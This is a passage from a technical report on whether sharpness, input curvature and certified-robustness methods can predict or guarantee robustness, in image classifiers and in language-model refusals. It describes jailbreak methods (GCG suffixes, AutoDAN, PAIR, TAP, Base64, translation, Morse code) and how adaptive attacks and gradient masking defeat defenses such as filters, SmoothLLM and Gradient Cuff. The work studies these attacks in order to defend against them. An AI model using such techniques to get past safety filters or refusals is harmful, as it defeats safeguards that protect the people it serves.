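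Overfitting also explains part of the strong correlation. Stutz and colleagues sorted their methods into three groups by robustness. On average, networks in the best group misclassified 54.3% of attacked test images, while those in the worst group misclassified 61.0% and were three times as sharp. With early stopping, the same groups' error rates were 53.6% and 54.4%. So the sharpness of the finished networks mostly reflected how far each had overfitted, and was a weaker guide to how robust each method could have been. All the networks had also undergone adversarial training, whereas a study of refusals would ideally compare models that may never have been trained on attacks.

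### SAM without adversarial examples

A more direct argument for flatness is that it seems to help networks that have never trained on attacks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) report that networks trained with SAM on unaltered images resisted attacks better than conventionally trained ones and lost no accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy and takes more computation, so they suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute in some circumstances. A follow-up, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), attributes the gain to SAM implicitly teaching the network "robust features", patterns that remain informative when someone alters the image.

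If that explanation is right, flatness may be only a by-product. SAM doesn't reliably produce flatter networks. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in large experiments that training with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better robustness. It also found, with classifiers trained on artificial data, that a tighter boundary between the classes could raise sharpness even when the classifier made no mistakes. A network that has to draw fine distinctions may need to be sharp. Walter and colleagues cite a related finding by Kanai and colleagues that smoothing a network's response to its inputs often makes its loss less flat in weight space.

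### What last-layer sharpness is made of

The studies so far report correlations. Walter and colleagues instead worked out what sharpness consists of in the last layer, which explains much of the confusion.

Their starting point is the last-layer Hessian, $(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\otimes\phi\phi^\top$. Its diagonal block for answer $j$ is $p_j(1-p_j)\,\phi\phi^\top$, where $p_j(1-p_j)$ is the rate at which the probability of that answer changes with its score. The trace of this block is $p_j(1-p_j)\|\phi\|^2$. Adding up these traces and multiplying by the squared size of the weights, as a correction for scale, gives

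$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\cdot\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\cdot\;\|\phi\|^2 .$$

This $\kappa$ is a simple upper bound on the relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues. Its middle factor measures uncertainty. It is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to one answer and largest when the network spreads the probability evenly. The Hessian doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a network that is certain and wrong gets the same value as one that is certain and right.

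### How far the guarantee reaches

Walter and colleagues used $\kappa$ to bound how much an altered input can raise the loss:

1. If the input moves by at most $\delta$, the features move by at most $L\delta$. When the features have length at least $r$, this is a relative change of at most $\Delta=L\delta/r$.
2. The last layer is linear, so this feature change has the same effect as a relative change of $\Delta$ in $W$.
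3. Expanding the loss in powers of $\Delta$ gives a slope term, a curvature term containing $\kappa$, and a remainder that depends on third derivatives.

They then drop the slope term on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. With $k$ possible answers and $m$ features, the bound becomes

$$\ell(\text{altered})-\ell(\text{original})\;\le\;\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3L^6}{24r^3}\,km .$$

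The guaranteed radius is the largest $\delta$ for which the right-hand side stays within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. A flatter network has a smaller first term and so a larger radius, but flatness does nothing to the second term. Even at $\kappa=0$, the radius only reaches

$$\delta=\frac{r}{L^2}\Big(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{km}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

With 10 answers, 512 features, $r=1$, $L=10$ and a tolerance of $\log 10$, the radius is 0.0022. Halving $L$ would quadruple the radius, but flattening the minimum further would not increase it. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound to be tight in practice, and they note that local Lipschitz constants are too hard to compute accurately for networks of realistic size.

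*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows with a small example that the step that drops the slope term is a mistake. Three training examples share the input 1, but two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best possible model gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. At that point the slopes of the three losses average to zero, but none of them is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows.

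The omission matters in trained networks as well. Opazo nudged the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, moving them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. A corrected bound keeps the slope. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between any two rows of $W$, a feature change $d$ satisfies

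$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi)\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2 .$$

The sharpness $\kappa$ no longer appears in the guarantee. Confidence still helps, because $\|g\|$ is at most $(1-p_y)D$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct answer, so the slope is small when the network is sure of that answer. However small the slope, the radius can never exceed $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}/D$, and converting it into a distance between inputs again requires dividing by $L$. The original theorem therefore fails as stated, but the corrected version still supports its main conclusion that confidence gives a network a limited region of stability, and that the rest of its robustness depends on how it turns inputs into features.

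(Opazo also points out that adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes $\kappa$ without changing any prediction, which is the rescaling objection in another form.)

### Flatter networks that are no harder to fool

To isolate the effect of flatness, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. Larger factors make the network flatter without retraining. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one scores 4 higher than the other. Doubling the last layer raises this margin to 8, which cuts $p(1-p)$ from 0.0177 to 0.00034. The squared weight size increases fourfold, but $\kappa$ falls by a factor of 13.

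They then tracked the loss during a weak attack that altered each CIFAR-10 image in 25 small steps and left the original network about 90% accurate. At $s=0.5$ the loss climbed steadily from the first step. At $s=50$ it stayed almost constant for most of the steps and then rose sharply. Flattening had created a wide stable region with a steep rise in loss at its edge, much like the one-dimensional example at the start of this report. The region was wider for images where the network was flatter before any alteration. This held for all four architectures they tried, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

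This result looks encouraging because a measurement at the starting point gave some indication of where the loss would rise sharply. However, rescaling the scores doesn't change the top answer, so every image that fools the original network also fools the rescaled one. Rescaling widens the region where the loss is stable, but an attacker can still get a wrong answer by changing the image as little as before.

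In a second experiment, Walter and colleagues attacked the rescaled networks with a stronger, standard method that follows the gradient of the loss. Accuracy under attack was 0% at $s=1$ and 93% at $s=100$, as high as without any attack. Measured sharpness tracked this apparent robustness closely. Yet the adversarial images made for the original network fooled the rescaled networks every time. Flattening had removed the gradient that the attack relied on, but it hadn't removed any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can mislead any study that correlates sharpness with the success rate of one gradient-based attack, because the correlation can be almost perfect even when flatter networks are no safer.

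The corrected guarantee reflects this better than $\kappa$ does. Multiplying the last layer by $s$ also multiplies $D$ by $s$, so the upper bound on the guaranteed radius shrinks even as $\kappa$ goes to zero.

An adversarially trained ResNet-18, by contrast, kept its loss stable over distances about 20 times as large, and its predictions were harder to change. But the trace of its Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so ranking the two by sharpness would have wrongly rated the ordinary network as more robust. Walter and colleagues attributed the larger trace to adversarially trained networks being less confident.

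### Flat where the network is confidently wrong

Sharpness also changes as an attack proceeds. Walter and colleagues measured it at each of the ten steps of a standard attack on CIFAR-10 images. It rose at first, peaked around the decision boundary, where the network gives two answers nearly equal probability, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. By then the image was in a wide, flat region, which they call an "uncanny valley", where the network gave the wrong answer with high confidence. They found the same pattern in four architectures and, in one of them, also in the four layers before the last.

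The last-layer formula predicts this rise and fall, and a simplified example of refusal shows what that could mean for jailbreaks. If a language model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability $p$, the sum in the formula is $2p(1-p)$. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the other two factors stay the same.

| Probability of refusing | Probability of complying | $p(1-p)$ |
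|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0099 |

When a jailbreak works completely, the model's safety behavior is exactly as flat at the altered prompt as it was at the original prompt, which the model firmly refused. Measuring sharpness only at the altered prompt therefore can't distinguish a successful jailbreak from a firm refusal.

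Measuring at the original prompt, before any attack, avoids this confusion, but the measured sharpness then depends partly on how confidently the model refuses. When refusal is likely, $p(1-p)$ is close to $1-p$, the probability of complying. A model that refuses with 99.9% probability is about ten times as flat as one that refuses with 99%, only because it is more confident. Refusal confidence is therefore the simple baseline that a sharpness measure has to beat. Within a single model, $\|W\|$ is the same for every prompt, so in this two-option case only the size of the features, $\|\phi\|$, could make $\kappa$ more informative than refusal confidence.

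The formula sums over every token the model could write next, so the result also depends on how the model splits probability among different ways of refusing. If a model gives 49.5% to each of two refusal openings and 1% to compliance, the sum is 0.51. If it gives 99% to a single refusal opening and 1% to compliance, the sum is 0.02. The first model looks about 26 times as sharp, although both are equally unlikely to comply.

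Walter and colleagues ran a small test on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, three language models with about 7 billion weights each. They measured sharpness as an automated jailbreak improved an adversarial prompt step by step. In each model, sharpness rose and then fell during some individual attacks, as it had for images. On average, sharpness came back down for Vicuna and, less clearly, for Guanaco, but prompts for Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. This is some evidence that the pattern occurs in language models, but not that it is typical.

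There is a theoretical reason for caution as well. Walter and colleagues justify looking only at the last layer by showing how curvature passes backwards through a network built from linear layers and ReLUs. If $H^l$ is the Hessian with respect to the inputs of the ReLUs in layer $l$, then

$$H^{l-1}=W_l^\top D_l H^l D_l W_l,$$

where $D_l$ records which ReLUs are switched on. Neither linear layers nor ReLUs add curvature of their own, so if the Hessian is zero at the output, it is zero in every earlier layer. They warn that this doesn't hold for transformers, because attention can introduce curvature. The formula for $\kappa$ still describes the last layer of a language model, which is linear in the same way. But a model whose last layer is flat may be sharp further down, and a refusal might depend on exactly those layers.

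Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. How much that matters depends on how far an attack moves from the original input or weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the conclusion for adversarial inputs, where an attacker can search widely for a failure. But it argues that fine-tuning moves a large model's weights very little, so a flat region around the starting point may be all the protection the model needs. That argument is about ordinary fine-tuning and the abilities a model keeps through it. An attacker who wants to remove refusals can choose the training data and keep training until the weights leave the flat region.

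## What can curvature around an input tell us, and what can it prove?

A more direct way to study altered inputs is to keep the weights fixed and measure how the output changes as the input changes. Researchers developed these methods on images too, and much of the mathematics has to change for text.

### From slope and curvature to a safe distance

Let $m$ be the margin at an input, and let $g$ be the length of the margin's gradient with respect to that input. This is the slope in the steepest direction, or how much margin an attacker removes per unit of distance at the start. Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Suppose it never exceeds $K$, in any direction, anywhere within the attacker's reach. After a distance $s$ the slope is then at most $g+Ks$. Adding up these slopes over a distance $r$, the margin falls by at most $gr+\tfrac12Kr^2$, and the answer can't change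 while this is less than $m$. The safe radius therefore solves

$$gr+\tfrac12Kr^2=m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2Km}-g}{K}.$$

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves a version for any number of possible answers. It computes a radius for each wrong answer and takes the smallest. A few made-up values show how the three quantities interact.

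| Margin $m$ | Slope $g$ | Curvature bound $K$ | Safe radius $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter of its value extends the radius from 1 to 1.46. But if the flatter model also has half the margin, or twice the slope, its radius is shorter than the sharper model's. Removing the curvature extends the radius only to $m/g$, which is 2 here. A study that compares models by curvature alone could easily rank them in the wrong order.

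The bound $K$ also has to hold throughout the ball of radius $r$, so measuring curvature only at the center is not enough. In the earlier example of two models, one of which has a cliff, both margins have a curvature of 0.04 at the center. Putting $K=0.04$ into the formula gives both a radius of 14.1, but the model with the cliff fails at a distance of 3.2. To find a valid radius for that model, we need to know that its curvature climbs to about 1.3 at a distance of 2.47. With $K=1.3$, the formula gives a radius of about 2.5, which is below 3.2.

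Real networks can have the same problem. As Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear in its input, so their Hessian at a given input is zero. Yet attackers easily fool ordinary ReLU networks. Curvature at a single point therefore proves nothing about robustness, though it might correlate with it.

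### Training for lower curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. Accuracy under a 20-step attack, which could change each colour value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, while the curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. They also derived the radius formula above for the loss, but they assumed that the loss is quadratic near the input, so the formula is an approximation and not a guarantee.

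To isolate the effect of curvature, they then fine-tuned networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the loss:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss at image $x$, $z$ is the direction in which a simple attack would move first, and $h$ is a fixed step length. The term is small if the gradient hardly changes along that step. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to point where curvature is highest. They used a finite step because curvature at a single point can reflect tiny variations that don't matter to an attacker.

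When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8, CURE raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 94.9% to 81.2%, about as much as under adversarial training. Because CURE changes curvature during training, these results are better evidence that curvature plays a causal role than a correlation across existing models would be. As with SAM, though, success in training doesn't show that measuring curvature can rank finished models by how easily they can be attacked.

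Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the short step with a search over every change the attacker may make. They define

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

the largest gap between the true loss and a straight-line forecast from the gradient at $x$. An attack within the limit $\epsilon$ can then change the loss by at most $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$, which is slope plus curvature again, with the curvature term covering the whole ball. Their training method penalises both parts.

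On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the resulting network kept 47% accuracy when an attack could change each colour value by up to 4. It took 7 hours to train. An adversarially trained network took 36 hours and kept 39.7%. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8, the best accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training. When the limit on ImageNet rose to 16, every method fell below 8%. Qin and colleagues also tested the published CURE network against stronger attacks than its makers had used. It scored 37.6%, so its robustness was largely real.

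The inequality is a theorem, but the value of $\gamma$ used in it comes from a gradient search that can miss the true maximum. Measuring $\gamma$ also takes nearly as much work as attacking the network, as does measuring the robust-loss flatness of Stutz and colleagues.

Later researchers have mostly used low curvature to improve adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely mitigate overfitting in adversarially trained networks. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a linearity penalty to prevent "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against attacks that take little compute suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones.

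### When the landscape misleads

Walter and colleagues deliberately caused gradient masking, which hid adversarial examples from a gradient-based attack without removing them. Developers have often done the same by accident. A random or wrong gradient can hide adversarial examples just as well as a zero gradient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many calculations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers attacked them by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging gradients over the randomness, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long calculation. They broke six of the seven completely and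 the other partially.

Gradient masking can make the loss jagged rather than flat. This happened around each image when Qin and colleagues trained networks against attacks of only one or two steps. The gradient then pointed in a useless direction, so weak attacks failed, but the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Their measure $\gamma$ did reveal the problem, since it was around 10 for these networks and around 0.1 for networks trained against longer attacks.

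Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that anyone can check for:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker who can't see the model's gradients does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

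They warn that the list may not catch every case. One further check is to try adversarial examples made for a similar network, which exposed the rescaled networks of Walter and colleagues. Another is to run an attack that uses no gradients. CURE passed this check. Its accuracy was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack and 41.1% under a 100-step gradient attack, so the gradients were still useful to an attacker.

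Defenses for language models can look strong for similar reasons. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that rejects prompts resembling gibberish, placed in front of Llama 3 8B. The attack used an automated search to choose 20 tokens to append to each of 50 harmful requests. None of the prompts got past the defense when the search used only the unfiltered model, but 99.3% succeeded when it ran through the filter and the model together. The judge looked only for refusal phrases, so some of these successes may not have been useful answers. A shorter version of the search succeeded 88% of the time without gradients and 43% with them. A flat gradient around a prompt therefore provides little protection against this kind of attacker.

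### Proofs that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance alters the model's answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin, which is the margin's largest slope anywhere. A margin of $m$ can't fall to zero within a distance of $m/L$. For example, if the margin is 2 and its largest slope is 4, the certified radius is 0.5.

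$L$ is hard to find. We can bound it by multiplying together the most each layer can stretch a distance. For ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2, this bound is 1,024, but the true value may be far lower because no single direction gets the maximum stretch in every layer. Second-order certificates use the radius formula with a proven value of $K$. Entesari and colleagues compute this value layer by layer and show that the resulting radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius whenever $K$ is small enough.

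Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, show how quickly such bounds loosen with depth. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify a radius of 0.5. With ordinary training, they could certify 54% of images for a two-layer network but none for three- and four-layer networks, although both deeper networks were over 98% accurate. In those networks, the proven bound on curvature was much larger than the curvature measured at test images. Penalising the bound during training raised the certified share to 88% and 90%, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. So this kind of certification depends heavily on training the network for it, and a certified radius of zero doesn't mean that an attack exists.

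### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't require analysing the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$ (not the slope). To classify an input, $g$ adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers and $f$ gives the right one on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Among all classifiers with that share, the one most vulnerable to a change $\delta$ splits the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Moving the input by $\delta$ reduces its share of right answers to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The right answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half,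 so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius $R$ is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result showing that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. If we treat $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the margin, its slope cannot exceed $1/\sigma$, and dividing the margin by that limit gives $R$. The limit comes from the added noise, and nobody could find it by examining the network.

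The certificate applies to $g$ and not to $f$. If $f$ is right on 99% of the noisy copies, the remaining 1% can include an image almost identical to the original, so $f$ itself may be trivially easy to fool. A developer who measures $p$ and then deploys $f$ without the noise has no guarantee. (Researchers can also add the noise to a model's weights, to certify how far the weights can move.)

$p$ also depends on how $f$ behaves far from the input. A standard-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ moves it a distance of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues therefore had to train $f$ on noisy images. Using 100,000 noisy copies of each image, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels.

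### Why token distance is a poor measure of meaning

In these image experiments, pictures within a small radius look the same to a person, so they should all get the same answer. No measure of distance between texts works as well. The usual choice is the number of tokens that differ, but changing one token can reverse the meaning of a request, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every token. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to the original. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that an adversarial sequence can be longer than the harmful request it accompanies and obvious to any reader.

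Someone could instead apply the radius formula to embeddings, where small changes are possible. But a ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding, and a certificate for that ball would then cover no other text. (Gradient Cuff, a jailbreak detector, uses an estimated slope around a prompt as a warning sign and not as a certificate.)

Chen and colleagues show that a certificate measured in changed tokens can be only so large and still be correct. A request's harmfulness may depend on two tokens, such as an action and its target. Changing both can make the request harmless, so a detector that is always right can't give the same answer to everything within two changes. The limit averaged 2.12 tokens across 50 harmful requests that the researchers annotated themselves.

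### What certificates for language models cover

*Erase-and-check*, the method of Kumar and colleagues, makes no use of slopes or noise. It relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. For attacks that add text at the end, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating up to $d$ times.
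3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the method checks is the original request. The method therefore catches every such attack on any request that the filter recognises in its original form. With Llama 2 as the filter, it certified 92% of harmful requests while letting through 97% of safe ones with $d=20$. With a small classifier trained for the task, it certified all 120 harmful test requests. On its own, that classifier's detection rate fell to 0% against a 12-token suffix. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies only to the whole system, not to the model inside it.

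If the added tokens can be anywhere, the method has to try every way of deleting up to $d$ tokens from the prompt. There are about 18 million ways to delete up to six tokens from a 50-token prompt. In the tests, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. The certificate also covers only additions, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request.

*SmoothLLM* is closer to randomised smoothing. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defense holds as

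$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the attack fails on one copy. Voting magnifies whatever happens on single copies. With ten copies, the defense holds 99.4% of the time if $\alpha=0.8$ but only 37% of the time if $\alpha=0.4$.

To calculate $\alpha$ without running the attack, the certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning it always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change. This is an assumption about sharpness at the altered prompt, where a defender wants the jailbreak to be fragile. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, because success rates decayed exponentially as more characters changed rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper substitutes a weaker, more realistic assumption that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$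 after such changes. However, the value of $\varepsilon$ comes from experiments with known attacks, and a new jailbreak written in ordinary language might tolerate many more character changes.

Chen and colleagues certify a smoothed safety detector without assuming anything about the attack. One version masks each token with probability $\beta$. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the original and altered prompts look identical whenever the mask happens to cover all $d$, which has probability $\beta^d$. The detector's average score, $p$ on the original prompt, therefore can't fall below

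$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect detector and two replaced tokens, this guarantees a score of only 0.01. The researchers had to set the rejection threshold at 0.000046, which means rejecting a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its masked copies looks harmful. Even then, the average certified radius was 1.8 tokens for a detector built on Llama 3 8B and 2.0 for one built on GPT-4o, close to the limit of 2.12. Raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the average radius to zero in the configurations they tested. In a separate test, they kept the first ten tokens fixed and certified replacements in the rest of the prompt and 20 units of padding. With random replacement tokens instead of masks, the average radius was 6.41, while the automated attacks they ran used suffixes of 20 tokens.

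| Method | Changes it covers | Certified size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Tokens added at the end | Up to 30 in tests | The filter recognises the original request |
| Erase-and-check | Tokens added anywhere | Up to 6 in tests | The same |
| SmoothLLM | An adversarial suffix | Any suffix that meets the assumption | Changing $k$ characters always breaks the attack |
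| Smoothed detector (Chen and colleagues) | Tokens replaced anywhere | About 1 to 2 on average | A very low threshold for rejecting prompts |

Newer methods cover different kinds of changes. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) protect the fixed structure of the prompt and randomly remove tokens from the rest. Most of the shortened copies should then miss the attacker's tokens, which is what such certificates rely on. If each copy keeps 10 tokens out of 50, three altered tokens are absent from just over half the copies, but four are absent from only 40%, too few for a guaranteed majority. The researchers also trained Llama 3 to handle the missing text, and cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. They measured that drop against particular attacks, and the proof covers only a limited number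 of changed tokens.

*CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness to replacing words with synonyms, but not to adding text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. It looks for substitutes that need less computation than a standard certificate, which takes about 2,000 runs of the model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certification to conversations with several turns.

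Erase-and-check is the only one of these methods whose certified changes clearly include a common jailbreak, the 20-token adversarial suffix. Role-play scripts can add hundreds of tokens, and translating a request or writing it in Morse code replaces all of its tokens. More computation wouldn't make a certificate that counts replaced tokens work against these attacks. "How do I poison my neighbour?" is one word away from "How do I thank my neighbour?" and much further from its own translation into Morse code. A radius large enough to include the Morse code version would also require the detector to reject the question about thanking a neighbour.

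## Is refusal steep around harmful prompts?

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) treats steep refusal behavior around a prompt as a sign that the prompt is a jailbreak. Such a sign only has to be right often enough to be useful, whereas a certificate has to hold for every prompt within its radius. The paper measures steepness directly in input space, but around prompts that already contain a jailbreak rather than around plain harmful requests.

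### Refusal loss and its slope

A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt $x$ as

$$\phi(x)=1-p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses. The loss is 0 if the model always refuses and 1 if it never does. To estimate it, they sample ten responses and count how many contain no stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

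A count of phrases has no derivative, so they estimate the gradient with noise. They add the same random vector to the embedding of every token, sample ten more responses, and record how much the estimated loss $f$ changes. With $P=10$ random vectors $u_i$ and a noise scale of $\mu=0.02$, the estimate is

$$g(x)=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

(Their printed formula omits the $1/P$, but the values they report fit the average.) The detector then works in two steps:

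1. Reject the prompt if $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time.
2. Otherwise, reject it if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold beforehand so that the detector rejects about 5% of a set of harmless prompts.

Both steps together take up to 110 responses per prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on two open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and six types of jailbreak. Gradients were larger around the jailbreaks than around ordinary prompts. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes the refusal loss around ordinary prompts as flat and close to 1, so noise rarely made the model refuse them. On Vicuna, the detector cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 25.7%, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead,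 the rate fell from 46.4% to 13.0%.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Refused, Llama 2 | Refused, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a string of tokens found by automated search | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | Searches for a fluent rewording | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | Has another language model reword it | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | The same, exploring several branches | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | Encodes it | 80.2% | 100% |
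| Translation | Puts it into another language | 94.6% | 81.1% |

They also adapted three of the attacks to the detector. The adapted PAIR cut Vicuna's refusal rate from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of attack and model, the refusal rate fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

### Steep, or merely undecided?

The probability of refusal has to change somewhere between a prompt that the model refuses and one that it answers, so a steep spot may mean only that a prompt lies near this boundary. The last-layer sharpness formula has the same property, since $p(1-p)$ peaks at one half. If steepness only indicates closeness to the boundary, counting refusals would be as informative as estimating a gradient.

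The way Gradient Cuff estimates its gradient makes the two hard to separate. Embeddings in these models have 4,096 dimensions, and ten random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. The length of the estimate is therefore roughly

$$\|g\|\approx\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{4096}{10}}\;\Delta\approx 1012\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the typical (root-mean-square) change in $f$ when noise is added. Each value of $f$ comes from only ten responses, so $\Delta$ is usually above zero even if the noise has no effect. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, with or without noise. Two samples of ten responses will typically differ by about 0.18, which gives a length of about 181. The threshold for Vicuna was 131, so the second step would usually reject this prompt even though the landscape around it is perfectly flat. A prompt that the model never refuses, with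 or without noise, would get a length of zero.

Sampling error can't explain the largest values, though. For GCG prompts on Vicuna, the median length was 876, so $\Delta$ was about 0.87. If a prompt has passed the first step, a change that large is possible only if the model answered the original at least 87% of the time and refused most of the noisy copies. Such a prompt would have looked safe from its refusal probability alone. On Llama 2 the median was 1,013, about the maximum the estimator can return. So the slope can add information about GCG prompts, whose success depends on an exact string of tokens. Hu and colleagues don't report lengths for the other attacks.

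In the paper's tests, adding the second step helped overall. On Vicuna, it raised the share of jailbreaks refused from 29.6% to 53.6%, while false alarms rose only from 0.8% to 1.0%. On Llama 2, the share rose from 69.8% to 79.7%, with no more false alarms. But the first step alone used only ten responses and a cutoff of one half, while the two steps together used 110 responses. A fairer comparison would spend all 110 on the unaltered prompt and apply a stricter cutoff. If a model refuses a jailbreak 5% of the time, ten responses have a 40% chance of including at least one refusal, and 110 responses have a 99.6% chance. Without this comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from steepness.

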